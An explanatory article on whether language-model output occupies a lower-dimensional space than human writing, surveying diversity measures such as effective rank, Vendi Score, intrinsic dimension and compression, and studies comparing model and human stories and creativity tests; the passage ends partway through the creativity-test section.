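# Does language model output occupy a lower-dimensional space than human writing, and why?

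## What "lower-dimensional" can mean for text

People who compare language model output with human writing often find the model output less varied, with the same metaphors, phrases and essay structures recurring. Some researchers express this geometrically. They represent texts as points in a space and describe the points from language models as lying in fewer dimensions than the points from people.

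That description covers several claims, which need different measurements and can be true or false independently. Telling them apart requires some setup, starting with a description of how the text is produced.

### How a language model generates text

The program first cuts text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the tokens so far, the model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax then turns the logits $z_1, z_2, \dots$ into probabilities that sum to 1:

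$$P(i) = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

If three candidate tokens have logits of 2, 1 and 0, for example, their probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The program draws one token at random with these probabilities, which is called sampling. It then appends the token to the text and runs the model again, until it draws a token that marks the end. Users can sharpen or flatten the probabilities before the draw with settings such as temperature. Because the draw is random, one prompt can produce many different answers, so it makes sense to ask how different they are.

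The logits depend on the model's weights, billions of stored numbers that developers adjust in stages. In pretraining, they feed the model a vast amount of existing text and adjust the weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The result is a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Post-training turns it into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate chosen example responses. Preference optimisation uses pairs of responses and raises the probability of the preferred one relative to the rejected one. A common method is direct preference optimisation (DPO). In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers, and training makes high-scoring ones more likely. When the score comes from something a program can check, such as a correct answer or a passed test, this is called reinforcement learning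 with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

The Olmo 3 model family, whose developers publish the training data and intermediate versions, is one example of how much data each stage of training uses. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) reports that the 7-billion-parameter base model was trained on about 6 trillion tokens, then on another 100 billion. The version that reasons before answering then went through SFT on roughly 2.3 million examples, DPO on 200,000 pairs and reinforcement learning on 105,000 prompts.

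Post-training stages have a conventional order, but developers depart from it. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes the standard sequence of SFT, DPO and RLVR for OLMo 2, the generation before Olmo 3. Apertus 1.5, one of the models in *Represented but misread* (2026), had reinforcement learning before DPO and a further alignment stage at the end, and one branch of Olmo 3 skips SFT and DPO. A finding that post-training reduces variety therefore applies to a particular sequence of steps and may not carry over to another model family.

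### Three claims under one description

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a token or a whole text as a point in space, so that similar items lie close together. A separate embedding model computes the list, which typically has a few hundred or a few thousand entries. The model fixes the list's length, which is the same for human and machine text, so the comparison is about how much of the space each set of points occupies.

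What counts as a point differs from study to study, and this is where the claims part ways.

One claim is about variation within a single text. *Intrinsic Dimension Estimation for Robust Detection of AI-Generated Texts* (2023) runs a passage of about 300 tokens through an existing language model (RoBERTa-base, for English) to get one embedding per token. It then estimates the intrinsic dimension of this cloud of points, which is the number of independent directions in which the points can vary locally, regardless of how many coordinates each point has. If machine text is lower-dimensional in this sense, its tokens have fewer degrees of freedom within one passage, but different passages may or may not resemble each other.

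Another claim is about how much answers to the same prompt vary. Each answer is a point, and the cloud is the set of answers to one prompt. Karouzos and colleagues drew 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks. The average distance between answers, on a scale explained below, was 0.32 for the Olmo 3 base model and 0.12 and 0.11 for two fully post-trained models built from it. This shows that post-trained models vary less than base models, but it does not by itself show that they vary less than people.

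The broadest claim is that everything models write, taken together, covers a smaller range than everything people write. *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) supports a claim of this kind by counting words and phrases. Its human corpora have a larger vocabulary and a greater variety of phrases, while its machine corpora rely on stock sequences. The phrase "one of the most", for example, occurs 2,787 times in the large machine corpus and 870 times in the human one. *Learn-to-Distance* (2026), which develops a detector for machine text, instead assumes in one of its proofs that machine text as a whole has strictly lower intrinsic dimension than human text. That assumption is not additional evidence for the claim.

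A corpus can also be narrow for two different reasons, which *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) explains with an example from ecology. Two forests can have the same fifty species of tree. In one, every plot contains all fifty, while in the other, each plot contains a single species that differs from plot to plot. Counting the species in each whole forest cannot distinguish them. Similarly, each model might repeat itself while different models write differently, or each model's output might be varied but span the same range as the other models' output. Distinguishing these cases takes at least two numbers, one for variation within models and one for variation between them.

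Individual texts can be rich even when a model's output as a whole has little variety. An extreme case would be a model that returned the same intricate short story every time. There are hints of something similar in real data. *Do LLMs produce texts with "human-like" lexical diversity?* (2025) compared 120 machine texts with 240 human ones and found more varied vocabulary within the individual machine texts, 43.0 against 38.5 on a measure that corrects for length. The corpus-level phrase counts, however, show less variety in machine text. These findings don't contradict each other, but the two studies used different material, so this isn't a controlled comparison.

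### Spread, directions and concentration

Once the points are chosen, the cloud they form can be "small" in different ways. The points can lie close together, they can vary along only a few directions, or most of them can sit in one or two clumps, called modes, with a few elsewhere.

Spread is the first of these properties and the one that researchers report most often. The usual measure is mean pairwise cosine distance. Take $K$ answers, scale each embedding to length 1, and write $\theta_{ij}$ for the angle between the embeddings of answers $i$ and $j$. Averaged over all pairs of different answers, the distance is

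$$D = \frac{1}{K(K-1)} \sum_{i \neq j} \big(1 - \cos\theta_{ij}\big)$$

The cosine is 1 when two embeddings point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, so $D$ is 0 for identical answers and near 1 for unrelated ones. Up to a factor of $K/(K-1)$, which corrects for comparing each answer with itself, $D$ equals the total variance of the cloud of embeddings, which is the average squared distance of the points from their centre. $D$ therefore measures how tightly the points cluster but not the shape of the cloud.

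Shape is in the covariance matrix of the cloud. Its eigenvalues $\lambda_1, \lambda_2, \dots$ are the variances along the cloud's principal directions, which are at right angles to each other. Dividing each by their sum gives shares $p_i$ that add up to 1. Roy and Vetterli (2007), in *The Effective Rank*, proposed to summarise the shares by the exponential of their entropy:

$$\text{effective rank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\Big)$$

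A common alternative is the participation ratio:

$$\text{participation ratio} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2} = \frac{1}{\sum_i p_i^2}$$

Both measures equal 1 when all the variance lies along a single line and $n$ when it is spread evenly over $n$ directions. In between, they can take fractional values. A tutorial by Del Giudice (2020) interprets the result as the number of equally important, independent dimensions that would be equivalent to the uneven ones in the data.

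Suppose a cloud has three directions with shares of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05. Its entropy is $-(0.9 \log 0.9 + 2 \times 0.05 \log 0.05) \approx 0.394$, so its effective rank is $e^{0.394} \approx 1.48$. Its participation ratio is $1/(0.81 + 0.0025 + 0.0025) \approx 1.23$. The cloud is strictly three-dimensional but nearly a line, so both figures are closer to 1 than to 3. The participation ratio is lower because squaring the shares gives small ones less weight. With three equal shares, both figures would be exactly 3.

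If every point moves halfway toward the centre, the variance along each direction falls to a quarter of its original value, and so does the total. Each direction's share of the total stays the same, so neither count of directions changes.

| Cloud | Variances along the three directions | Total variance (spread) | Effective rank | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round | 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.30 | 3 | 3 |
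| Round, pulled halfway in | 0.025, 0.025, 0.025 | 0.075 | 3 | 3 |
| Stretched | 0.27, 0.015, 0.015 | 0.30 | 1.48 | 1.23 |

The two round clouds have the same number of directions but very different spreads. The round and stretched clouds that share a total variance of 0.30 differ only in their number of directions. A drop in cosine distance alone therefore does not show that the output is lower-dimensional in the ordinary sense.

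Effective rank also differs from intrinsic dimension, although writers use "dimension" for both. A coiled wire extends in three directions, so its effective rank can be close to 3, but the wire's intrinsic dimension is 1 because a point on it can only move forward or back. Neuroscientists have disputed whether brain activity is high- or low-dimensional, and an article in The Transmitter argues that the dispute came largely from the lack of a single definition of "dimension".

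The third property, concentration, is how often the most common kind of answer occurs. Schaeffer and colleagues asked fifteen models for a metaphor about time, fifty times each, and had another model label what each answer compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of the 750 answers. Some answers listed several metaphors; among the 617 that gave exactly one, the river's share was 85.1%. The effective number of comparisons, again calculated as the exponential of the entropy of the shares, is 1.86. This calculation uses only labels, so it does not depend on distances between embeddings.

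These properties can diverge widely in the same data. Of the study's twelve topics, time had the smallest spread within a single model, with an average cosine of 0.854 between two answers. Yet it was the second most diverse topic by effective rank and the most diverse by participation ratio. This is because most answers cluster tightly around the river, and the little variation that remains points in many directions. Whether answers about time are "low-dimensional" therefore depends on which measure one uses. Schaeffer and colleagues rank their topics by spread, which seems right for their purpose because they ask how tightly answers bunch together.

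### The Vendi Score and what it mixes together

A fourth measure turns up in many recent papers. Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, start from a matrix of similarities. For $n$ items, the entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the similarity between items $i$ and $j$, with every item having similarity 1 to itself. Divide the matrix by $n$, take its eigenvalues $\lambda_i$, and compute

$$\text{Vendi Score} = \exp\Big(-\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\Big)$$

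The Vendi Score is 1 if all items are identical and $n$ if no two of the $n$ items have anything in common, so it measures the effective number of dissimilar items. This is an advantage over average distance, which levels off as the number of kinds of answer grows. With two, four and eight equally common, wholly unrelated kinds of answer, the average distance is about 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875, while the score is 2, 4 and 8. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends the Vendi Score to a family of scores that give more or less weight to rare items.

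Friedman and Dieng point out that the Vendi Score is the effective rank of the similarity matrix. However, researchers usually subtract a cloud's centre before computing its effective rank, and the Vendi Score leaves the centre in. For a tight cluster of answers, the one direction that every answer shares then accounts for nearly all of the total, and the score falls toward 1 regardless of how the answers differ around the centre.

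If sixteen answers are all equally far apart, their variance after centring is spread evenly over fifteen directions, so the effective rank is 15 no matter how close together they are. But their Vendi Score is about 4.2 if the pairwise distance is 0.32, and about 1.9 if it is 0.12. Karouzos and colleagues found these average distances for the base model and one of the post-trained models, with average Vendi Scores of about 3.4 and 1.8. The match is loose because these are averages over many tasks, but most of the drop in Vendi Score could come from answers moving closer together, with no loss of directions. Karouzos and colleagues caution that the two measures use the same similarity matrix, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

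Few measures isolate one property in practice. In *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) tested 21 measures against a slightly different set of properties, taken from work on diversity in ecology and economics: how many categories the data contain, how evenly items fall into them, and how far apart the categories are. They built series of datasets that varied only one of these properties and checked whether each measure put the datasets in the right order. No measure responded to one property alone. On sentences from Wikipedia, mean pairwise distance, the most popular measure, did clearly worse than several others, including the Vendi Score. Each dataset had 10,000 items, so it is hard to know how much of this ranking of measures holds for sixteen answers to one prompt.

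### What the numbers depend on

Each of these measurements misses any variation that its embedding model doesn't capture. Su, Velayuthan and colleagues (2026), in *emb-diversity*, compared 826 essays by people with 826 by language models on the same questions. With an embedding model for meaning, the mean pairwise distance was 0.825 for the human essays and 0.824 for the machine ones. With an embedding model for style, it was 0.348 for the human essays and 0.089 for the machine ones. By these measures, the machine essays were far more uniform in style but about as varied in meaning. The near-tie on meaning doesn't show that models have as many ideas as people about any one question, because much of the distance between essays comes from differences between the questions, which were the same for both sets.

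Text length also affects these comparisons. In the comparison of vocabulary above, the machine texts averaged 466 tokens and the human texts 273. The machine texts also contained nearly twice as many distinct words, 249 against 131, but much of that gap is expected because they were longer. *The Statistical Signature of LLMs* (2026) measured how well a compression program could shrink documents as sentences were added one by one, and found that machine text became more compressible as it got longer, while human text did not. A study of short answers could therefore miss a difference that a study of long ones would find. Many embedding models also accept only a limited number of tokens and ignore the rest of a long text unless the researcher splits it up.

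The number of texts has a similar effect on counts of directions. Sixteen points can vary around their centre in at most fifteen directions, whatever produced them. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (2025) shows that the participation ratio is badly biased in small samples and that existing measures of this type all depend on sample size. This complicates comparisons between one model and many. In the metaphor study, the average effective rank was 17.4 within a model and 43.7 for all models pooled, but each within-model calculation used 50 answers and the pooled calculation used 750, so some of the increase may come from the larger sample.

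A comparison also has to specify which human writing it uses. Fifty answers from one model may not be comparable to fifty answers from fifty people, since one person asked the same thing fifty times would presumably repeat themselves too. The people might be students, novelists or users of a web forum. People may also give similar answers to some prompts, so a similarity score means little without a baseline for how similar people's answers to that prompt are. The image of time as a river, for example, goes back at least to Heraclitus, and a model that keeps using it might have lost variety or might be reproducing human habits faithfully. Only human answers to the same prompt could settle which. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect such answers from crowdworkers in a small pilot, but dropped the data because they suspected that a language model had written most of the submissions.

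## The intrinsic dimension of a single text

The claim that a single machine-written text has fewer degrees of freedom than a human one comes mostly from one paper. In *Intrinsic Dimension Estimation for Robust Detection of AI-Generated Texts*, Tulchinskii and colleagues reported that human writing has an intrinsic dimension of about 9 in several languages that use alphabets, and that the machine text of the time was about 1.5 lower. Later work found that genres of human writing differ from each other by more than that, and the gap between human and machine text seems to have shrunk or disappeared for newer models.

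### From tokens to a dimension

The calculation starts from the cloud of token embeddings described earlier. A model called the encoder computes these embeddings. With RoBERTa-base as the encoder, each embedding has 768 entries. Their values depend on the surrounding text, so the same word maps to a slightly different point each time it appears.

The next step is to join the points into a minimal spanning tree, which is the network of straight links that connects every point with the smallest possible total length. What matters is how fast this total grows as more points go in. Suppose $n$ points fill a $d$-dimensional region evenly. Each point then has $1/n$ of the volume to itself, so the typical distance to a neighbour is proportional to $n^{-1/d}$. The tree has $n-1$ links, so its total length grows roughly as

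$$L(n) \approx C \, n \cdot n^{-1/d} = C\,n^{1-1/d}$$

On a plot of $\log L$ against $\log n$, this is a straight line with slope $\kappa = 1 - 1/d$, which gives

$$d = \frac{1}{1-\kappa}$$

For points on a line, adding points between the two ends doesn't lengthen the tree, so the slope is 0 and the dimension is 1. For points in a square, quadrupling the number of points doubles the tree's length, so the slope is 0.5 and the dimension is 2.

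The result is the persistent homology dimension. Persistent homology, a method from topology, tracks how separate clumps of points merge as points are linked over longer and longer distances. The distances at which clumps merge are the lengths of the tree's links, so computing the tree is enough.

For a real text, Tulchinskii and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. Choose eight subset sizes, evenly spaced from 40 tokens up to the whole text.
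2. For each size, draw seven random subsets of the tokens, build the tree for each, and keep the median total length.
3. Fit a straight line to the logarithm of the length against the logarithm of the size, and take its slope.
4. Do this twice more with new random subsets, average the three slopes, and convert the average into a dimension.

The repetition is necessary because, when the slope is close to 1, the formula turns small differences in slope into large differences in dimension. A slope of 0.889 gives a dimension of 9, and a slope of 0.867 gives 7.5. Going from 40 tokens to 300 multiplies the length of the tree by about 6.0 at dimension 9 and about 5.7 at dimension 7.5. The whole reported difference between human and machine text corresponds to that gap of about 5%. An error of only 0.01 in the slope moves an estimate of 9 by roughly 0.8.

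An earlier version of the algorithm, which did less averaging, gave results for single texts that varied by up to 35% depending on the random seed. It could also return a negative dimension when the slope exceeded 1. Estimates for short texts are still unreliable. For example, one human sentence listing the places along a road scored 5.6, while a two-sentence machine passage about a raid on a refugee camp scored 31.

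### The gap in 2023

The human texts had an average intrinsic dimension of 9.49 for Wikipedia articles, 9.21 for Reddit stories and 9.59 for Stack Exchange answers, with standard deviations of 1.0 to 1.3. Tulchinskii and colleagues compared these with continuations of Wikipedia passages by GPT-2 XL, OPT-13b and GPT-3.5, which scored around 8 regardless of the generator. For other languages, they had ChatGPT continue Wikipedia pages from the title and first sentence, and switched to a multilingual encoder, XLM-R. Human text scored near 9 in most European languages, near 10 in Spanish and Italian, and near 7 in Chinese and Japanese. Machine text scored lower than human text in all ten languages.

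The dimension of individual texts varies by more than a point in either direction, so the two groups overlap considerably. A classifier using only the dimension correctly labelled 76% to 84% of the Wikipedia texts, depending on the generator, compared with 50% for guessing.

A higher dimension does not mean better writing. Strings of random tokens scored highest, and a single token repeated 512 times scored lowest. Text generated at a high temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more common, scored above human text. The 2023 result therefore applies to fluent text generated at moderate settings and would reverse for rambling output.

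### Estimators and encoders

Several other estimators exist, and most of them look only at each point's immediate surroundings. In $d$ dimensions, the number of points within a radius $r$ grows as $r^d$, and the maximum likelihood estimator (MLE) fits $d$ to this growth. TwoNN uses even less information, namely the distances $r_1$ and $r_2$ from a point to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. For evenly spread points,

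$$P\!\left(\frac{r_2}{r_1} \le t\right) = 1 - t^{-d}, \qquad t \ge 1$$

so in high dimensions the second neighbour is usually only slightly farther away than the first. On the same human texts, these methods give quite different figures:

| Estimator | Wikipedia | Reddit stories | Stack Exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| TwoNN | 5.85 | 5.70 | 5.95 |
| Persistent homology | 9.49 | 9.21 | 9.59 |
| MLE | 11.83 | 11.55 | 12.13 |

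The figure of 9 therefore means little without the name of the estimator. Still, different estimators tend to rank texts similarly. *Unveiling Intrinsic Dimension of Texts* (Pedashenko, Kushnareva et al., 2025) compared four estimators on three encoders, and every pair of results had a correlation above 0.45. The persistent homology dimension agreed best with the rest.

The measured dimension also depends on the encoder. Across six sizes of the Qwen3 model, the median dimension of the same human texts rose from 9.4 with the smallest to 10.4 with the largest. When Pedashenko and colleagues shuffled the inner letters of every word, the median rose from 8.7 to 11.2 with Gemma as the encoder but stayed at 9.1 with RoBERTa. Replacing a fifth of the letters with lookalike characters raised the figure with Gemma and lowered it with RoBERTa. The dimension thus describes a text as a particular model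 represents it, so raw numbers from studies with different encoders aren't comparable.

### Genre moves the number more than authorship

Tulchinskii and colleagues presented the dimension as an invariant of human writing, about the same whatever the subject or the writer's skill, but they tested only three kinds of English text. Pedashenko and colleagues studied a much wider range, with 172,750 texts of at least 150 tokens, and did most of their content analysis on the human-written ones. With Gemma as the encoder, scientific and technical sources averaged 7.5 to 8, news and encyclopedias 8 to 9, and opinion, forum posts and fiction 9 to 10.5. Biomedical papers had the lowest values and short stories the highest. The difference between those two genres is larger than the reported difference between human and machine text.

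The two studies' results differ even for stories. Both used fiction written by Reddit users in response to prompts, which scored slightly below Wikipedia in the 2023 study and well above it in the later one. Pedashenko and colleagues found nearly the same order of genres with all three of their encoders, including RoBERTa, so the choice of encoder probably doesn't explain the difference. Excluding short texts may explain some of it.

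Difficulty has a similar effect. In a set of 189 texts, each with elementary, intermediate and advanced versions, the average intrinsic dimension was 9.5 for the elementary versions and 12.5 for the advanced ones. Simplifying a text for learners therefore lowered its dimension by an average of 3, twice the supposed effect of machine authorship.

The common factor seems to be vocabulary. With RoBERTa, the dimension correlated at 0.71 with a measure of varied word choice and at −0.60 with the overlap of content words between neighbouring sentences. In well-formed text, it showed little relation to measures of grammatical variety. This makes sense because a scientific abstract repeats its technical terms, and two occurrences of the same word tend to lie close together, which shortens the tree's links between them.

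The conference version, *Unveiling Intrinsic Dimension of Texts* (2026), adds a small test of whether style causes the differences. Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote 40 human texts in styles that had been associated with high or low dimensions. The rewrites in personal, narrative or conversational styles averaged 8.9 to 9.6, higher than the originals. Some academic and report-like styles raised the dimension and others lowered it. So a language model can produce text in the range of human fiction and opinion writing when asked for that style.

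The 2023 gap remains credible despite this, because the machine texts in that study continued the same Wikipedia pages as the human texts. But this evidence suggests the gap may simply reflect that the models of the time were more repetitive than human writers, or wrote in a plainer and more uniform register.

### Newer generators

If the dimension mostly reflects how varied the word choice is, the gap should close as models use a richer vocabulary. In the vocabulary comparison described earlier, individual machine texts already used a more varied vocabulary than human ones, so by this account their dimension should not be especially low.

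Detection results are consistent with this. In *Robust AI-Generated Text Detection by Restricted Embeddings*, Kuznetsov, Tulchinskii and colleagues (2024) added GPT-4o texts to the 2023 data for Wikipedia, Reddit and Stack Exchange. They trained a classifier on the dimension of texts from one source and one generator, then tested it on the others. It worked steadily across sources for GPT-3.5 text, but in their words it "completely fails" on GPT-4o. Pedashenko and colleagues, whose paper shares several authors with both earlier ones, take this as a sign that the difference is shrinking for newer models.

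The classifier's failure does not show whether the intrinsic dimension of GPT-4o's writing rose to the human level or exceeded it. Kuznetsov and colleagues also suggest that a hidden watermark in GPT-4 output may have disrupted the detectors, but they offer no evidence of one. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so the figure of 1.5 describes generators several generations old.

*Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text* (Quaremba, Yan and colleagues, August 2026) tested the dimension-based detector more broadly, on sixteen datasets from four benchmarks. It compared the detector with linear probes, which are simple classifiers that work on a language model's hidden states. A hidden state is the list of numbers that a model computes for a token at one of its layers. The probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and compares the sum with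 a threshold. Each score below is the probability that a detector ranks a random machine text as more machine-like than a random human one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Benchmark | How its four datasets differ | Dimension alone | Linear probes, averaged over layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DetectRL | Type of text | 0.56–0.77 | 1.00 |
| MultiSocial | Language of social media posts | 0.49–0.58 | 0.92–0.96 |
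| RAID | Generator | 0.48–0.54 | 0.97–0.99 |
| TSM | Wikipedia editing task | 0.47–0.59 | 0.90–0.98 |

Three of these benchmarks make detection by intrinsic dimension difficult for reasons unrelated to newer models. Social media posts are often too short for a stable estimate. RAID mixes genres and sampling settings within each dataset, and both affect the dimension. Some of the machine texts in TSM are lightly edited human passages. The dimension did best on DetectRL, where each dataset contains one type of text, as the genre results would suggest. But a difference between human and machine text that appears only when genre, length and sampling settings are all held constant gives little support for a general claim about machine text.

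### Why predictable text need not be low-dimensional

A low intrinsic dimension does not necessarily mean that the next token is predictable. Predictive entropy measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. It is the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, $-\sum_i p_i \log p_i$, and is low when one token has most of the probability. The model computes the logits behind these probabilities by multiplying the last hidden state by an output matrix, so the entropy depends on how hidden states line up with that matrix. The output matrix does not affect the intrinsic dimension of a given set of hidden states, which depends only on how they lie relative to each other.

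Pedashenko and colleagues use a scaling argument to show that neither intrinsic dimension nor entropy determines the other. Suppose every hidden state vector doubles in length. All distances in the cloud double, and so does the length of every tree, but the slope on the logarithmic plot stays the same, and so does the dimension. The logits also double (ignoring any constant terms). Logits of 2, 1 and 0, which gave probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, become 4, 2 and 0, which give 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02, so the entropy falls from 0.83 to 0.44. Reversing the sign of every hidden state preserves all distances, and therefore the dimension, but with a suitable output matrix it can take the entropy from near its maximum to near zero.

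Trained models are not arbitrary, so the two quantities could still be correlated in practice. Pedashenko and colleagues found almost no correlation after correcting for text length, except among texts with very low dimensions. Before the correction, the quantities appeared correlated because both varied with length. Evidence that a model has become more certain of its next token is therefore not evidence that its texts have a lower intrinsic dimension.

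### When each point is a whole text

Quaremba and colleagues also compared the geometry of Llama-3-8B's internal representations of human and machine text, mainly using Wikipedia articles. They report that machine text has lower entropy, effective rank and intrinsic dimension (estimated with TwoNN), and that a larger share of its variance lies along a single direction. The pattern held in other genres and on the four benchmarks, but it was sometimes weaker, particularly where the data mixed several generators or included attempts to evade detection.

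They describe this as consistent with the 2023 finding, but the two results seem to concern different objects. Their formulas treat the data as a matrix with one entry per sample, and their probes represent each text by the hidden state of its last token. Each point in these clouds is then a whole text, and each cloud is a collection of many texts. The result is therefore evidence about the range of a corpus and has no direct bearing on how much the tokens vary within one passage.

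Three of the four measures also overlap. Entropy here (as distinct from predictive entropy) summarises how evenly the variation spreads over directions, much as effective rank does, and the share of the leading direction comes from nearly the same numbers. Only the intrinsic dimension adds a separate kind of information. The human articles also have many authors, while the machine articles come from a handful of models, which could account for some of the narrowing.

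### Lying elsewhere and filling fewer dimensions

The success of the linear probes does not show that model output has a lower dimension than human writing. A linear probe works when a flat boundary can separate two sets of points, which depends on where the sets are rather than on the dimension of either.

Machine text could lie in a different region from human text while being just as varied, or it could be less varied and lie in the middle of the human range. The first case is like two identical sheets of paper, one held above the other. Both are two-dimensional and equally large, yet a flat boundary between them separates them completely. The second case is like a sheet of paper through the middle of a ball of cotton wool. The sheet has fewer dimensions than the ball, but no flat boundary can separate the two.

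Quaremba and colleagues suggest that the narrower shape of machine text plausibly explains why a flat boundary separates it so well from human writing. The shape might contribute, since tight clusters are easier to separate, but a difference in position alone would be enough. Most of their other findings concern position. Probes trained on different datasets learned similar directions, and 10 to 100 examples were enough to find one. Human texts that AI had edited more heavily scored further along the machine direction, as expected if editing gradually moves a text from one region toward another.

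The probes worked almost as well after the researchers reduced each hidden state from 4,096 numbers to 100, using directions computed from human and machine texts together. This shows that the difference between the two groups survives in a fairly small space, but not which group occupies more of that space.

Position also depends partly on subject and source. Kuznetsov and colleagues trained a similar linear classifier on averaged RoBERTa embeddings. It was almost perfect on the kind of text it was trained on, but averaged 73% on other kinds. The probes on Llama's hidden states generalized better, with average scores of 0.81 to 0.99 on datasets not used in training, so some of the shift appears to be common to machine text.

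### Compression, a measure without embeddings

All of these results depend on a neural network's representation of text, but file compression offers a check that doesn't require one. The program gzip shortens a file by replacing each repeated string of characters with a short pointer to an earlier occurrence. The compression ratio is the compressed size divided by the original size, so a lower ratio means more repeated structure.

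*The Statistical Signature of LLMs* applied this to continuations of the same openings written by people and by six models. Among passages of nearly equal length (466 to 489 words), the machine-written ones had lower ratios on average. A smaller vocabulary does not explain the difference, since words were about as evenly distributed in both groups, and the GPT-4o models' text was highly compressible even though its vocabulary was fairly varied. Its regularity lay in recurring sequences, which a measure that mostly tracks word choice could miss.

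The gap became clear only after about 20 sentences in these continuations. It took about 50 sentences in a comparison of 9,279 Wikipedia pages with their counterparts in Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that a language model rewrites and expands. The two encyclopedias converged again toward 500 sentences, probably because the model had rewritten mostly the beginnings of pages and kept more of the human text further down. Among short posts, however, those by AI agents on Moltbook, a social network for such agents, were slightly less compressible than human posts on Reddit.

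Compression therefore supports the idea that longer machine texts are more regular than human ones, at least for the models in the study. But it can't replace intrinsic dimension as a measure. Pedashenko and colleagues found a correlation of only a little over 0.3 between the two, and most texts had a dimension between 10 and 25 times their compression ratio. A text that gzip shrinks to half its size could thus have a dimension from 5 to 12.5, a range that includes the averages of both human and machine writing.

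## Models compared with people on the same task

Many studies that measure how similar models' answers are don't include human answers for comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that this is true of the paper that described models as converging on an "Artificial Hivemind". When researchers have made the comparison, they have usually found that models vary less than people. But the size of the gap depends heavily on what they held fixed, and in a few comparisons it disappears or reverses.

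### Stories from the same prompts

In *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, Thennal D K and Hatzel (2026) took 44 prompts from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where users post story ideas for others to write. For each prompt they chose two human stories of 200 to 300 words, each with at least 100 upvotes. The two were posted within 15 minutes of each other, so neither writer is likely to have influenced the other. Ten models each wrote two stories for every prompt. Four were frontier models of the time (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5), three were open models with about 30 billion parameters, and three were versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 from different stages of post-training.

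In each comparison, a judge reads a reference story and two candidates, all from the same prompt, and picks the candidate whose narrative is closer to the reference. The two candidates always come from different sources, and all human writers count as one source. If the source made no difference, each candidate would win half the time.

Human annotators judged 100 of these triplets, with two annotators per triplet, and agreed on 86%. When the reference came from one model and the candidates from a person and a different model, they chose the model's story 91% of the time. When the reference was human and the candidates came from another person and a model, they still chose the model's story in 8 of 11 triplets. That sample is too small to rely on, since choosing at random would give 8 or more about one time in nine.

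To judge more triplets, Thennal D K and Hatzel used three automatic methods. GPT-5 judged some triplets directly. For others, it broke each story into themes, actions and outcomes, and the researchers compared embeddings of these parts. They also trained a small model to judge triplets. The three methods agreed with the human annotators 81%, 82% and 77% of the time, respectively.

The embedding method covered all ten models and 53,240 triplets. For most models, a story was closer to the same model's other story than to a rival candidate in 80% to 90% of cases. For people, the figure was 30.8%, so in about 70% of cases a human story was closer to a model's story than to the other human story from the same prompt.

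This may seem odd, but a little geometry explains it. Suppose the human stories for a prompt scatter around their centre with variance $\sigma^2$, the model stories scatter around theirs with variance $\tau^2$, and the two centres are a distance $\delta$ apart. The average squared distance between two human stories is $2\sigma^2$, and between a human story and a model story it is $\sigma^2 + \tau^2 + \delta^2$. The model story is closer on average only if

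$$\tau^2 + \delta^2 < \sigma^2$$

So the model stories must be less spread out than the human ones and lie fairly near the middle of the human range. Thennal D K and Hatzel describe this as convergence on a generic "mean" story that resembles many individual human stories but lacks the variety between them. The 30.8% figure averages over rival stories from all ten models, which suggests that even together the models are less varied than the human writers. The argument is approximate, because being closer in most comparisons is not quite the same as being closer on average.

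The result also differs by type of model. Counting only its most confident judgements, GPT-5 judged a human story closer to another human story than to a model's story in 6.8% of cases for the frontier models, 21.6% for the mid-sized open models and 50.0% for the Olmo 3 versions. The small models' stories were also uniform, but they lay further from human writing, so neither the human nor the model candidate resembled the human reference much. Thennal D K and Hatzel attribute the trend to scale and post-training, but the groups differ in many other ways. All the human figures rest on the same 44 pairs of stories.

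Changing the temperature did little to reduce how often a model's stories matched each other. The experiment covered settings from 0.2 to 1.0 on the Olmo 3 versions, with the small trained model as judge. The SFT version's match rate fell from 99.2% to 76.9%, but the rates for the two versions with further training hardly changed. A temperature of 1.0 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, so the experiment did not test the effect of extra randomness from the sampler.

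The human stories are short amateur pieces upvoted on a single forum, and professional or longer fiction could give different results. The upvote filter is unlikely to have created the gap, since selecting for one audience's taste should make the human stories more alike.

### Creativity tests

Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, gave three standard creativity tests to 22 models and 102 people recruited online. The journal version appeared in 2026 as *Large language models are homogeneously creative*. In the Alternative Uses Task, the subject lists creative uses for an everyday object such as a fork. In Forward Flow, the subject starts from a word such as "snow" and writes a chain of up to 20 words, each prompted by the one before. In the Divergent Association Task, the subject lists ten nouns that are as unrelated to each other as possible.

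For the main analysis, Wenger and Kenett kept seven models, each from a different developer. They joined each model's or person's answers to a prompt into one string, computed its embedding, and measured cosine distances between different models and between different people. They also scored the originality of each subject's answers, roughly how far the words lie from the prompt or from each other.

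| Test | Distance between models | Distance between people | Originality, models | Originality, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternative Uses | 0.459 | 0.738 | 0.711 | 0.696 |
| Forward Flow | 0.534 | 0.835 | 0.603 | 0.637 |
| Divergent Association | 0.665 | 0.819 | 0.801 | 0.753 |

Taken one at a time, the models' answers were about as original as the people's. But the models gave much the same answers as each other, partly because they used many of the same words.

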